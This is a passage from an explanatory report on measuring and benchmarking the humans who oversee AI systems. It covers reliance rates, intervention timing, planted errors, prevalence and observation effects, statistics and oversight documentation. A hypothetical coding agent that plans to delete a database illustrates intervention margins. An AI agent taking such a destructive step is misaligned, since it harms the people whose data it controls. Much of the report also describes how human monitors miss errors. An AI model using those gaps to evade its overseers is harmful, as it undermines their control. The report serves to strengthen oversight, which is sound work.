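Nadia accepted 20 wrong recommendations. The first table does not show whether she would have got those claims right by herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, find this out by having people decide twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. They then calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
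- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose Nadia had first judged all 1,000 claims unaided and got 895 right. Of her 105 mistakes, 95 were on claims where the software was right. She switched to the software's answer on 57 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On 40 claims, she was right and the software was wrong. She kept her answer on 30 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. She abandoned the other 10 correct answers after seeing the recommendation. Those 10 are half of the software errors she accepted. On the other 10, her unaided answer was also wrong. Resisting bad advice better would help her avoid the first kind of error, but she would need more knowledge or a clearer file to avoid the second.

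Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, the first rate rose to 39% and the second hardly changed. A single measure of how often people agreed with the AI would not have shown this difference.

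Neither rate means much without the other. A person who never changes her mind scores 100% on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right, so much of their apparent vigilance was reluctance to change an answer.

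Both rates also leave out every case where the person and the AI agree at first. In Nadia's test that is 865 of the 1,000 claims, including the 10 that both got wrong, which nobody is likely to notice. The method also changes the job, because the person has to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces show the recommendation from the start, and that people may become attached to their first answer.

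Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and ten reported relative AI reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for these last two. Nadia's final decisions agree with the software 93.2% of the time, and she switched to its answer in 67 (50%) of the 135 cases where she initially disagreed with it. Neither figure shows whether she was right to agree or switch. Trust questionnaires don't show this either, as Raees and Papangelis note, because someone can trust a system highly and still follow its bad advice.

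### Better than the AI, or better than the person?

Nadia alone is right on 89.5% of the claims, the software alone on 95%, and the two together on 94.2%. The software has improved Nadia's accuracy, but the joint result is still 0.8 percentage points below the software's own. The office should compare the joint result with Nadia's own if it is deciding whether to give its caseworkers the software, and with the software's if it wants to know whether her supervision is worth having.

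Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. Their own participants did not pass it, since their final accuracy, with or without explanations, was not significantly different from their unaided accuracy.

A result like Nadia's can lead to contradictory diagnoses. She seems to rely on the software too little, because together they do worse than the software alone. But she also accepted 20 wrong recommendations, which could suggest that she relies on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it.

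This method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, counting only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Part of the person's shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Nadia followed the AI in 67 of 135 disagreements, though it was right in 95. If nothing in the files could have helped her tell which 95, the ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI every time and got 95 of the disputed claims right, compared with Nadia's 87.

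The two losses have different remedies. An office might reduce reliance loss by telling Nadia how accurate the software is, and discrimination loss by improving the display or giving her a stronger incentive to study each file. The ideal is hard to calculate because the tester has to estimate what a perfect reasoner could have inferred from the information on the screen.

Joint accuracy can also mislead because approving everything unread scores 95%, more than Nadia does. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of such a low-effort strategy the "AI floor", and a joint score has to be compared with it. The score also doesn't show how a team reached it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise joint accuracy from 50% to 60%, with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, but every one they accept is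 right. With the second, they accept 90%, and every override is a mistake.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so Nadia scores lower than someone who approves everything unread, even though she halves the harm. A tester should therefore repeat the same comparisons using harm instead of accuracy wherever there are defensible estimates of how much harm each type of error does.

The office might also use the same staff time differently. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides the case if the two disagree. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate across the ten datasets. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

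### Time to intervene

A correct override can still come too late. For live systems, the tester needs to record two durations, both starting when the first sign of trouble becomes available to the supervisor. Time to intervene ends when her action takes effect, and time to harm ends when the damage is done. Her margin is the time to harm minus the time to intervene.

Suppose a coding agent displays a plan to delete a database, and the deletion becomes irreversible 40 seconds later. The developer takes 15 seconds to notice the plan, 12 to decide, and 5 to find the stop button, and the agent then takes 6 to halt. The total is 38 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2. Recording each stage separately shows where to save time. A louder alert could help the developer notice the plan sooner, but only the provider can make the agent halt faster.

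An average reaction time would be misleading here. The developer may be fast in most trials but too slow to prevent harm in a few, and trials in which he never notices the plan have no reaction time. The share of dangerous actions that he stops before harm occurs is a safer measure. It needs to be reported with a false-stop rate, because a developer who halts the agent every ten seconds will nearly always stop dangerous actions in time.

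Office work also has deadlines, even if they are weeks away. If 6 of Nadia's 30 correct overrides came after the family had suffered the full harm, only 24 would count, and her net risk reduction would fall from 52% to 40%.

### Confidence, awareness and workload

The remaining measures concern the supervisor's state of mind. They can help explain a poor result, but none can replace a test of what she catches.

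Nadia's confidence is well calibrated if her stated certainty matches her record. If she says she is 90% sure of each of 200 verdicts but is right on only 160, or 80%, she is overconfident by ten percentage points. Overconfidence matters because people who overrate their own ability can dismiss good advice, a problem that *Knowing About Knowing* examines. An office could also use well-calibrated confidence to decide which files to send to a second reviewer.

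Calibration is too easy to achieve to be the only measure. If Nadia said "94% sure" about every file, her confidence would match her accuracy almost exactly but wouldn't help anyone find her mistakes. A tester also needs to know whether she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes two ways to measure this, though it applies them to AI systems. One is a curve that compares the share of right answers given with high confidence to the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, at every possible cut-off for "high". The other, called meta-d′, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a scale like that of d′. Even with a perfect score, Nadia might be guessing on most files, because the score would show only that she knows when she is guessing.

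Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around her, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley developed a test of it in the 1980s, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester runs a simulation, freezes it at unannounced moments and blanks the screens. The supervisor then answers questions about the situation, and the tester checks her answers against the simulator's records. For the coding agent, the questions might be which files it has just changed, whether those changes fit its instructions, and what it is about to do.

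SAGAT is more objective than asking people how aware they feel, and it can show which information the supervisor missed. But the freezes interrupt the work, so the method belongs in a simulator, not a live office. Memory affects the answers, and the questions may teach supervisors what to watch for. A developer could also answer every question correctly and still hesitate to press the button.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The tester can average the six ratings or weight them by how much each mattered in that task. High scores may reveal overload among the office's staff before their hit rates fall.

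A low NASA-TLX score is ambiguous. Nadia might report little effort because the screen is well designed or because she has stopped reading the files. In a job as uneventful as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a low workload is itself part of the problem. NASA-TLX has no universal pass mark, and people's ratings of their own performance are not evidence of how they performed.

### What each measure needs and misses

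| Measure | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate and false-override rate | Reference truth for wrong and right outputs | Severity of errors; whether the supervisor acted in time |
| Override rate | Log of decisions | Whether the overrides were right |
| Share of overrides that were right | Reference truth for the overridden outputs | Errors she accepted; changes with the AI's error rate |
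| Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) | Hit rate and false-override rate | Differences between kinds of error; unreliable with few errors |
| Net risk reduction | Both rates, the AI's error rate and the cost of each mistake | Disputed costs; rare catastrophes hidden in an average |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | A decision before the advice, one after it, and reference truth | Errors that the person and the AI share; the first decision changes the job |
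| Joint performance | Results for the AI alone, the person alone and both together | How the team reached its score; other ways to use the staff |
| Time to intervene against time to harm | Time stamps for the first sign, the action, its effect and the harm | Needless stops; trials in which nobody reacts |
| Calibration of confidence | A stated probability for each verdict, and reference truth | Skill at the task; whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones |
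| Situation awareness (SAGAT) | A simulator, unannounced freezes and a record of the true state | Whether she acts on what she knows |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Ratings from the supervisor after the task | Whether low effort reflects good design or inattention |

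## How can a benchmark for supervisors be built?

Most of these measures need cases with known right answers. Ordinary work rarely supplies enough of them, so a tester has to assemble a set. A careless choice at almost any stage of assembling them can make a poor supervisor look good.

### Decide what she has to catch

The benefits office should begin with the harm, such as a family losing income it is entitled to, and work back to the software errors that could cause it. These might be misread payslips, failed data transfers, or a rule applied to the wrong kind of household. For each type of error, the tester writes down who should catch it, what that person can see, and how soon they must act. An error that nobody could detect from the screen belongs in a test of the product and should not lower Nadia's score.

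Gaube and colleagues add that the organisation must settle whether supervisors work alone or in teams, and the test should match that arrangement.

The tester also has to decide which aids to leave on. Suppose a second program flags unusual incomes for the caseworkers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing people with and without such a checker, because good results with it do not show that they could cope if it failed.

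### Find cases with a known answer

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast screening, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used 50 mammograms with cancers confirmed by biopsy and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. The benefits office has no equivalent of a biopsy, so it could have two senior caseworkers decide closed claims again from the original documents, without seeing the software's recommendation or each other's answers. Claims that went to appeal already have a ruling, but they are probably harder than the average claim.

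Answer keys contain mistakes too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of chip designs. At first, most of the models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. *RTLReviewBench* attributes these apparent misses to faults in the simulations that supplied the right answers. If several good caseworkers "miss" the same error, the tester should recheck the key before concluding that they were wrong. Recommendations the key marks as correct need rechecking too, since an override counted as false may have caught a real error.

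### Plant the errors

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the office would have to work out the correct decision in about 1,000 files to find 50 natural errors. Planting errors takes less work. The tester takes a verified file and changes the software's reading of a payslip from 900 to 1,900 a month, which leads to a wrongful refusal and a matching on-screen explanation. She can choose the type of error and how much harm it would do.

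Testers can easily forget to include omissions among the errors they plant, and a test with only false statements won't show whether their staff find omissions harder to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in scientific papers, in which every AI reviewer struggled when the error was an omission. People may not find omissions harder than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

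The mix of errors also affects the score. The peer-review benchmark used equal numbers of each type, although nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Suppose a caseworker catches 90% of misread payslips and 20% of failed data transfers. With equal numbers of each, her hit rate is 55%. If failed transfers make up four-fifths of the software's real errors, her hit rate falls to 34%. The tester should report each type separately, then weight the results by how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

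Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. When *RTLReviewBench* compared the two on identical designs, AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Perhaps this was because a planted bug often changed a single visible symbol, while the real bugs were in code that a language model had written to look right. The result shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is for human reviewers.

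A common check on realism is to ask experts which errors are planted. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise reports no evidence that experienced programmers could reliably tell the difference. However, this check doesn't establish that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The programmers in *SWE-Synth* saw each bug together with its fix, so they never had to find it, and two errors can look equally natural while one is much harder to notice.

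*Tampered ML* (2026) uses a more demanding procedure. Reviewers see an original experiment and an altered one side by side, without labels, and choose the sounder design. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted bugs for realism from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (something like an honest mistake). The benefits office could do both, and it could also reuse real errors that its software made and somebody later discovered. If caseworkers catch far more of the invented errors than the real ones, the invented ones are too easy.

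Gan and Gan state that planted errors measure only how well supervisors detect the types of error that somebody thought to plant. Making the errors more realistic does not remove this limit.

### Reproduce the people and the working day

The participants should resemble the people who will do the job, including those who are new, part-time or unenthusiastic. Volunteers may be keener than colleagues who did not volunteer.

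The benchmark should also reproduce the conditions in which supervisors work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI agents described adjusting how closely they checked to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure they concentrated on finishing. One participant said that after deciding the AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". A caseworker who has four minutes for each file at work should therefore have four minutes in the test, with the same screen and the same queue. She also needs time to settle into her usual habits, because a glaring error in the first file will make her more suspicious of the next 50 than she would be at work.

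A realistic session lasts as long as a real shift. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings in Norway by their position in a batch. True and false positives both became rarer later in the batch, which suggests that the radiologists grew less inclined to flag anything. A half-hour test would miss such a change, as would a long test with all the planted errors near the start.

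### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

To save time, the office might plant an error in every second file. Nadia would then probably catch a larger share of errors than she does at work, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur (the prevalence effect).

Evans and colleagues measured how often radiologists miss cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months in a working hospital, they slipped 100 mammograms into the screening queue of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because the readers also knew that the second session was an experiment.

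*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards reporting nothing, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ clearly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

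If a test full of errors moved Nadia to a neutral criterion, her hit rate would rise from 60% to 84% and her false-override rate from 4% to 16%, with no change in her d′. An office that reported only the hit rate from this test would overstate her hit rate at work by 24 percentage points.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes by seven students did even worse. If each voter is more likely than not to make the same mistake, adding voters makes the majority more likely to make it.

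Nearly all of this research is about searching images. Checking a benefit claim is mostly reading and arithmetic, so the effect could be smaller or larger there. The safest course is still to keep errors about as rare in the test as they are at work, but at a rate of 1%, a test with 50 errors needs 5,000 files. A compromise that needs fewer files is to estimate d′ from a test with many errors and the criterion from real work. The tester should also match the feedback people get on the job, since Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

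### People who know that it is a test

Health workers clean their hands more often when they can see somebody checking. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports a rate 24 percentage points higher under open observation than under covert observation, and earlier studies found gaps of 7 to 34 points. The professional guidance *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* therefore advises against using open observation to estimate how often staff clean their hands in routine care.

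Results vary for more complicated work. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of ways to assess primary care, describes one study in which quality scores were a median of 16.4 points higher under observation than with actors posing as patients, and another that found a negligible difference. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms for an experiment.

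The effect of knowing about a test probably depends on the kind of failure. Cleaning one's hands takes little more than deciding to do it. A caseworker who knows about the test can likewise decide to open every payslip, but that won't help her apply a regulation she never learned. Open tests are therefore likely to inflate scores most where people usually fail by not looking. Because the laboratory result went in the opposite direction, a tester can't simply subtract a standard correction from the score.

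### Fix the scoring before anyone sees the results

Caseworkers do more than accept or override the AI's output. They also ask for another document, pass the file to a manager, or override a wrong refusal but then enter the wrong amount. Whoever builds the benchmark has to decide beforehand which of these responses count as catching the error.

A test's error rate can depend heavily on how inconclusive answers are scored. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 disguised test cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that works mainly for the city's police. Examiners judged whether the same gun had fired two bullets or cartridge cases. They never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of 386 true matches and 106 of 143 true mismatches. The laboratory counted those answers as satisfactory,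 and many of them may have been right, since some of the evidence was deliberately poor. The error rate is zero under the laboratory's rule, but it would be 43% if every inconclusive answer on these pairs counted as a failure.

The tester should also choose the comparisons in advance. To measure what the software contributes, the tester should have some caseworkers decide the same claims without it. To compare two screen designs, the tester should assign people to them at random and use the same planted errors for both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests comparing designs like this as one way to test compliance.

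Planting errors sets the AI's accuracy, which can distort the comparison with the AI alone. If the tester puts errors in half the files, the software is right 50% of the time, and almost any caseworker will appear to improve on it. To calculate the net risk reduction, the tester should instead take the hit rate and the false-override rate from the test, correct them for any shift in criterion, and combine them with the software's real error rate.

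### How many errors, and how many people?

Suppose a caseworker catches 45 of 50 planted errors. Her hit rate is 90%, but a different 50 errors might have given a different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so she might miss as many as one error in five or as few as one in twenty-five. Nadia's 30 out of 50 gives an interval from 46% to 72%.

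An office may want to show that a supervisor catches at least some minimum share of errors. The simplest test allows no misses. A supervisor with a true hit rate of 90% has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of catching all of n errors, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. Catching all 29 therefore shows a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a hit rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

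If 1% of files contain an error, a test with 29 errors needs 2,900 files, and one with 299 errors needs 29,900. Requiring supervisors to catch every error also fails many good ones. Someone who catches 97% of errors would fail the 29-error test 59% of the time. Allowing a few misses is fairer, but the test then needs more errors.

A benchmark's right recommendations need as much thought as its wrong ones, because they contribute most of the uncertainty in the score when false alarms are rare. Gan and Gan consider reviewers who detect half of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases estimates their d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, or a confidence interval of roughly half a point either way. Raising the number of right cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16.

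All these calculations treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for one person facing many unrelated errors, but not for pooling several people's results to draw conclusions about supervisors in general. Suppose four caseworkers each face 50 planted errors. Three catch all 50 and the fourth catches 30. Together they catch 180 of 200, or 90%, and the formula gives a narrow interval from 85% to 93%. But three of them scored 100% and one scored 60%, and the next person the office hires could resemble either kind. If the tester treats each caseworker as a single observation, the interval runs from 58% to beyond 100%, which shows that four people are too few for a useful estimate.

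Statisticians often express the loss as a design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of errors each person faces, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are compared with answers from different people. Ten caseworkers with 50 errors each give 500 answers. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 500 answers give about as much information as 85 independent ones. For a hit rate of 90%, the interval widens from 87%–92% to about 82%–95%. Narrowing it requires testing more people, because giving each person more errors hardly helps.

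A test can also have too few errors. If all ten caseworkers see the same 50 errors, the test has still sampled only 50 ways the software can fail.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares people and AI agents on office tasks, calculates its confidence intervals for people by repeatedly resampling the participants, so the intervals reflect differences between them. Resampling cannot make up for having too few participants. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether an AI audit tool helps researchers find errors planted in a paper. All eight participants got the same corrupted paper, which made the comparison fair, but with only four people in each group, one unusually sharp reader could account for much of any difference.

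### Simulation or live work

A provider can run a simulation before it sells the system. Every participant can face the same errors, including dangerous ones, without anyone getting hurt. But participants know they are being tested, the errors are usually more common than in real work, and the session is too short for boredom to set in. Secretly planting errors in live work largely avoids these problems. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

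*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston centre built such a programme across six fields, including blood alcohol, drugs and fingerprints. A quality division separate from the analysts invented cases and submitted them through the police property room, 973 in all between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts finished 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

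Making the tests realistic takes a lot of work. Staff recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, because several blood kits had consecutive case numbers, or because a crowbar carried fingerprints where nobody using it would have put a hand. The quality staff began to write messily or with their other hand. They also offered a gift card to anyone who correctly identified a test, with a one-dollar fine for a wrong guess. The programme aims for tests to make up about 5% of monthly casework, and the centre estimates that running such a programme takes at least two full-time staff.

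Live tests can harm outsiders unless the tester prevents it. The benefits office should never alter a real family's pending claim, because a caseworker who missed the planted error would cut off their income. It should use invented claimants and block any payment or letter that would follow the caseworker's decision. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and kept them out of the official record. In Houston, staff kept test profiles out of the national DNA database and told officers that the tests used their names. For a coding agent, the planted action should run in an isolated copy of the system, so that approving it deletes nothing real.

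The supervisors have interests too. The radiologists had consented in writing, and a hospital ethics board had approved the study. Supervisors can agree to be tested with planted cases without spoiling the test, as long as nobody knows which cases are planted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planted errors for people overseeing agents and suggests that someone who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. It also warns that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into performance ratings, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. For example, a caseworker who fears for her bonus will look for planted files and may neglect other kinds of errors.

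Planting errors can change the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained the letter, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare letters in the ordinary displays. When there were two possible targets, participants improved mainly on the one that the extra displays showed more often. An office that plants many misread payslips may therefore train its staff to catch misread payslips. That training is useful, but their score would then be a poor measure of how well they catch failed data transfers. Planting errors rarely, varying their type and delaying the feedback should all reduce this distortion.

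Only simulation is possible before release. Afterwards, covert planting at a low rate can test whether the simulated result holds in real work.

### Leaks, fading skills and new models

A benchmark becomes less useful as people learn its contents. Two Houston analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same drug sample and realised it was a test when they noticed that their results were almost identical. The centre now gives such samples to analysts who sit apart. Studies of radiologists face the same risk when someone reads a test set twice, so *Radiologist Self-training* counts only first readings. The benefits office needs a stock of unused files, a record of who has seen which, and a small team that knows the answers. It can publish its method and some retired examples while keeping the live set private.

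Skills also change, so Gan and Gan recommend repeating comparable tests over time. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance, though other changes may have contributed. They also show why one person's retest may reveal little. They measure capability as the square of d′, and a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.8. In their example, skill declines by about 0.37 in one period, far too little for a single retest to detect. The office would need more cases, longer gaps between tests, or results from many people.

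A software update makes a retest necessary even if the staff have not changed. The update may remove the errors they had learned to spot and add others that look more plausible. Planted errors copied from the old version would then test a skill the staff no longer need. *How to Test for Compliance* leaves open how often to repeat empirical tests after updates or changes of personnel. A reasonable policy is to run a short test after each update and the full test when the types of error, the screen or the workload have changed.

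### When the right answer is in dispute

Some cases have no agreed right answer. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, and people disagree about what fairness requires. The tester can still ask a panel to decide such cases, as long as she treats its verdict as an informed judgement and not as a fact.

The panel members should answer separately before they discuss the case, because otherwise the most senior member may sway the rest. Their raw agreement can mislead because some of it would occur by chance. Suppose two experts each call 10% of recommendations unfair and agree on 90% of all recommendations. Judging at random at those rates, they would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it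 is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The experts agree more than chance would predict, but hardly enough to justify marking a caseworker wrong for agreeing with one of them.

Dropping every disputed case gives a cleaner answer key but makes the test easier, because it removes the hard judgements. *Tampered ML* lets its reviewers call a planted flaw "ambiguous", and the office could keep such cases in a separate group. For these, it would score whether a caseworker's decision fell within the range the panel found defensible, and whether she noticed that the case was doubtful. A sensible standard for her agreement with the experts is how often they agree with one another. *CoworkerBench* applies this standard to an automated judge, which agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

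For discrimination, a benchmark can avoid part of the dispute over which decisions are right by using paired cases, which work like the matched files that test tracking. The tester writes two versions of a claim that differ only in a protected trait, such as the ethnic origin suggested by the claimant's name, and has the software recommend payment for one and refusal for the other. If the caseworkers accept both recommendations, they have failed to correct the unequal treatment. The two claims should have had the same outcome, and the tester can know this without settling which outcome was right.

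Giving both versions the same recommendation tests whether the caseworkers themselves discriminate. Suppose they treat the two versions differently in 20 of 100 such pairs, and are harsher on the minority claimant in 15 of those 20. If the trait made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of bias.

Paired cases have limits. A caseworker who refuses everybody would pass the test, because they treat both cases in every pair alike. Some traits legitimately matter, as disability does for a disability benefit, so a difference in treatment within a pair is not always unfair. Paired cases also test only one idea of fairness, equal treatment of people in the same position, and cannot show whether the rules themselves put one group at a disadvantage.

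## What can interviews, observation and work records show?

Suppose the benefits office tests Nadia with planted errors and finds that she catches most misread payslips but few failed data transfers. Her score doesn't show why. She may never have learned that transfers can fail, the screen may hide the evidence, or her manager may have told her to stop sending such files back. To find out, someone has to interview her, watch her work or examine her work records.

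### Asking, watching and rating

The cheapest instrument is a checklist, on which an assessor marks each condition as met or not met. Spain has an official one for the AI Act. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) could supply the headings. It is published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The paper restates the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues in practical terms and adds that operators must be able to override a system without fearing consequences from their employer.

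The wording of the items matters a lot. An office can answer yes to "Can caseworkers override a recommendation?" just because its software has an override button. It is much harder to use a policy document to satisfy an item such as "Produce three overrides from last month and show what happened to each payment."

In a structured interview, the assessor asks every supervisor the same questions and scores the answers against a key written beforehand. Questions about real events work better than questions about attitudes. For example, the assessor might ask a supervisor about the last recommendation they overturned, and give two points for naming evidence that did not come from the software, one for describing only a vague unease, and none if they cannot recall a case. The assessor should come from outside the supervisor's chain of command, because a supervisor whose manager discourages overrides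 is unlikely to say so to that manager.

An observed walkthrough tests whether she can intervene. The assessor opens a copy of the system, tells her that a particular refusal is wrong, and asks her to stop the letter before it goes out that evening. He records each step, the time it takes, any help she needs, and whether the payment in the copy changes. Because he has told her about the error, the exercise does not show whether she would have noticed it.

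To judge noticing as well, an expert can watch a recording of her handling a doubtful file and rate it against a rubric, a scale that describes each level of performance. For a refusal based on a wrong income figure, the rubric might be:

| Score | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts the refusal without opening the payslip |
| 1 | Opens the payslip but misses the conflict with the recorded income |
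| 2 | Notices the conflict but does nothing that would stop the refusal |
| 3 | Notices the conflict, explains it and stops the refusal in time |

These scores are ranks, so the difference between 0 and 1 may not equal the difference between 2 and 3. The assessor should report how many files received each score, because an average of 2 could come from consistently mediocre work or from a mixture of excellent and careless work.

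In an incident review, which takes place after harm has occurred, the reviewer reconstructs what the system displayed, what the supervisor saw and what she could still have done. The reviewer then assigns the failure to a category, such as missing information or lack of authority. A review that examines only the supervisor's conduct can miss other causes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. As EDPS recounts, the American accident investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising.

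Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. The office can reduce this bias by mixing in similar cases that ended well and hiding the outcomes until the reviewers have judged each case. Incident reviews also miss failures that nobody discovered.

### Writing down who does what

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues covers the whole oversight arrangement, including the people around the supervisor. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes the purpose, tools, staff and reporting lines of the oversight. Finally, it sets out how those staff monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

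The organisation can fill in the oversight part of the template up to three times, once for each type of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. Users may skip whatever does not apply to them.

Teams of co-authors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of poor sound. A technician monitors fairness figures for groups of applicants, and compliance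 officers judge whether a reported problem is unfair.

According to Gaube and colleagues, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers. In the completed form, both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the AI, everyone decides at their own discretion, and each reports problems to the others. If scores for non-native speakers began to fall, each could reasonably expect somebody else to act. The form also makes the hiring manager responsible for finishing quickly, which gives her a reason not to look for problems.

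Testing individuals would not have found this gap, since each overseer might perform perfectly alone. But the hiring case is a worked example, not an audit of a functioning company. It shows that the template can expose a flaw on paper. Researchers would still need to test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

### What supervisors do when someone watches or asks

A document describes the job as the organisation intends it. Two recent studies looked at how people actually go about it.

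*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all of whom had graded student work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had already graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human overseer, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future. Afterwards the groups discussed their experiences and, in a second session, built paper models of a better screen.

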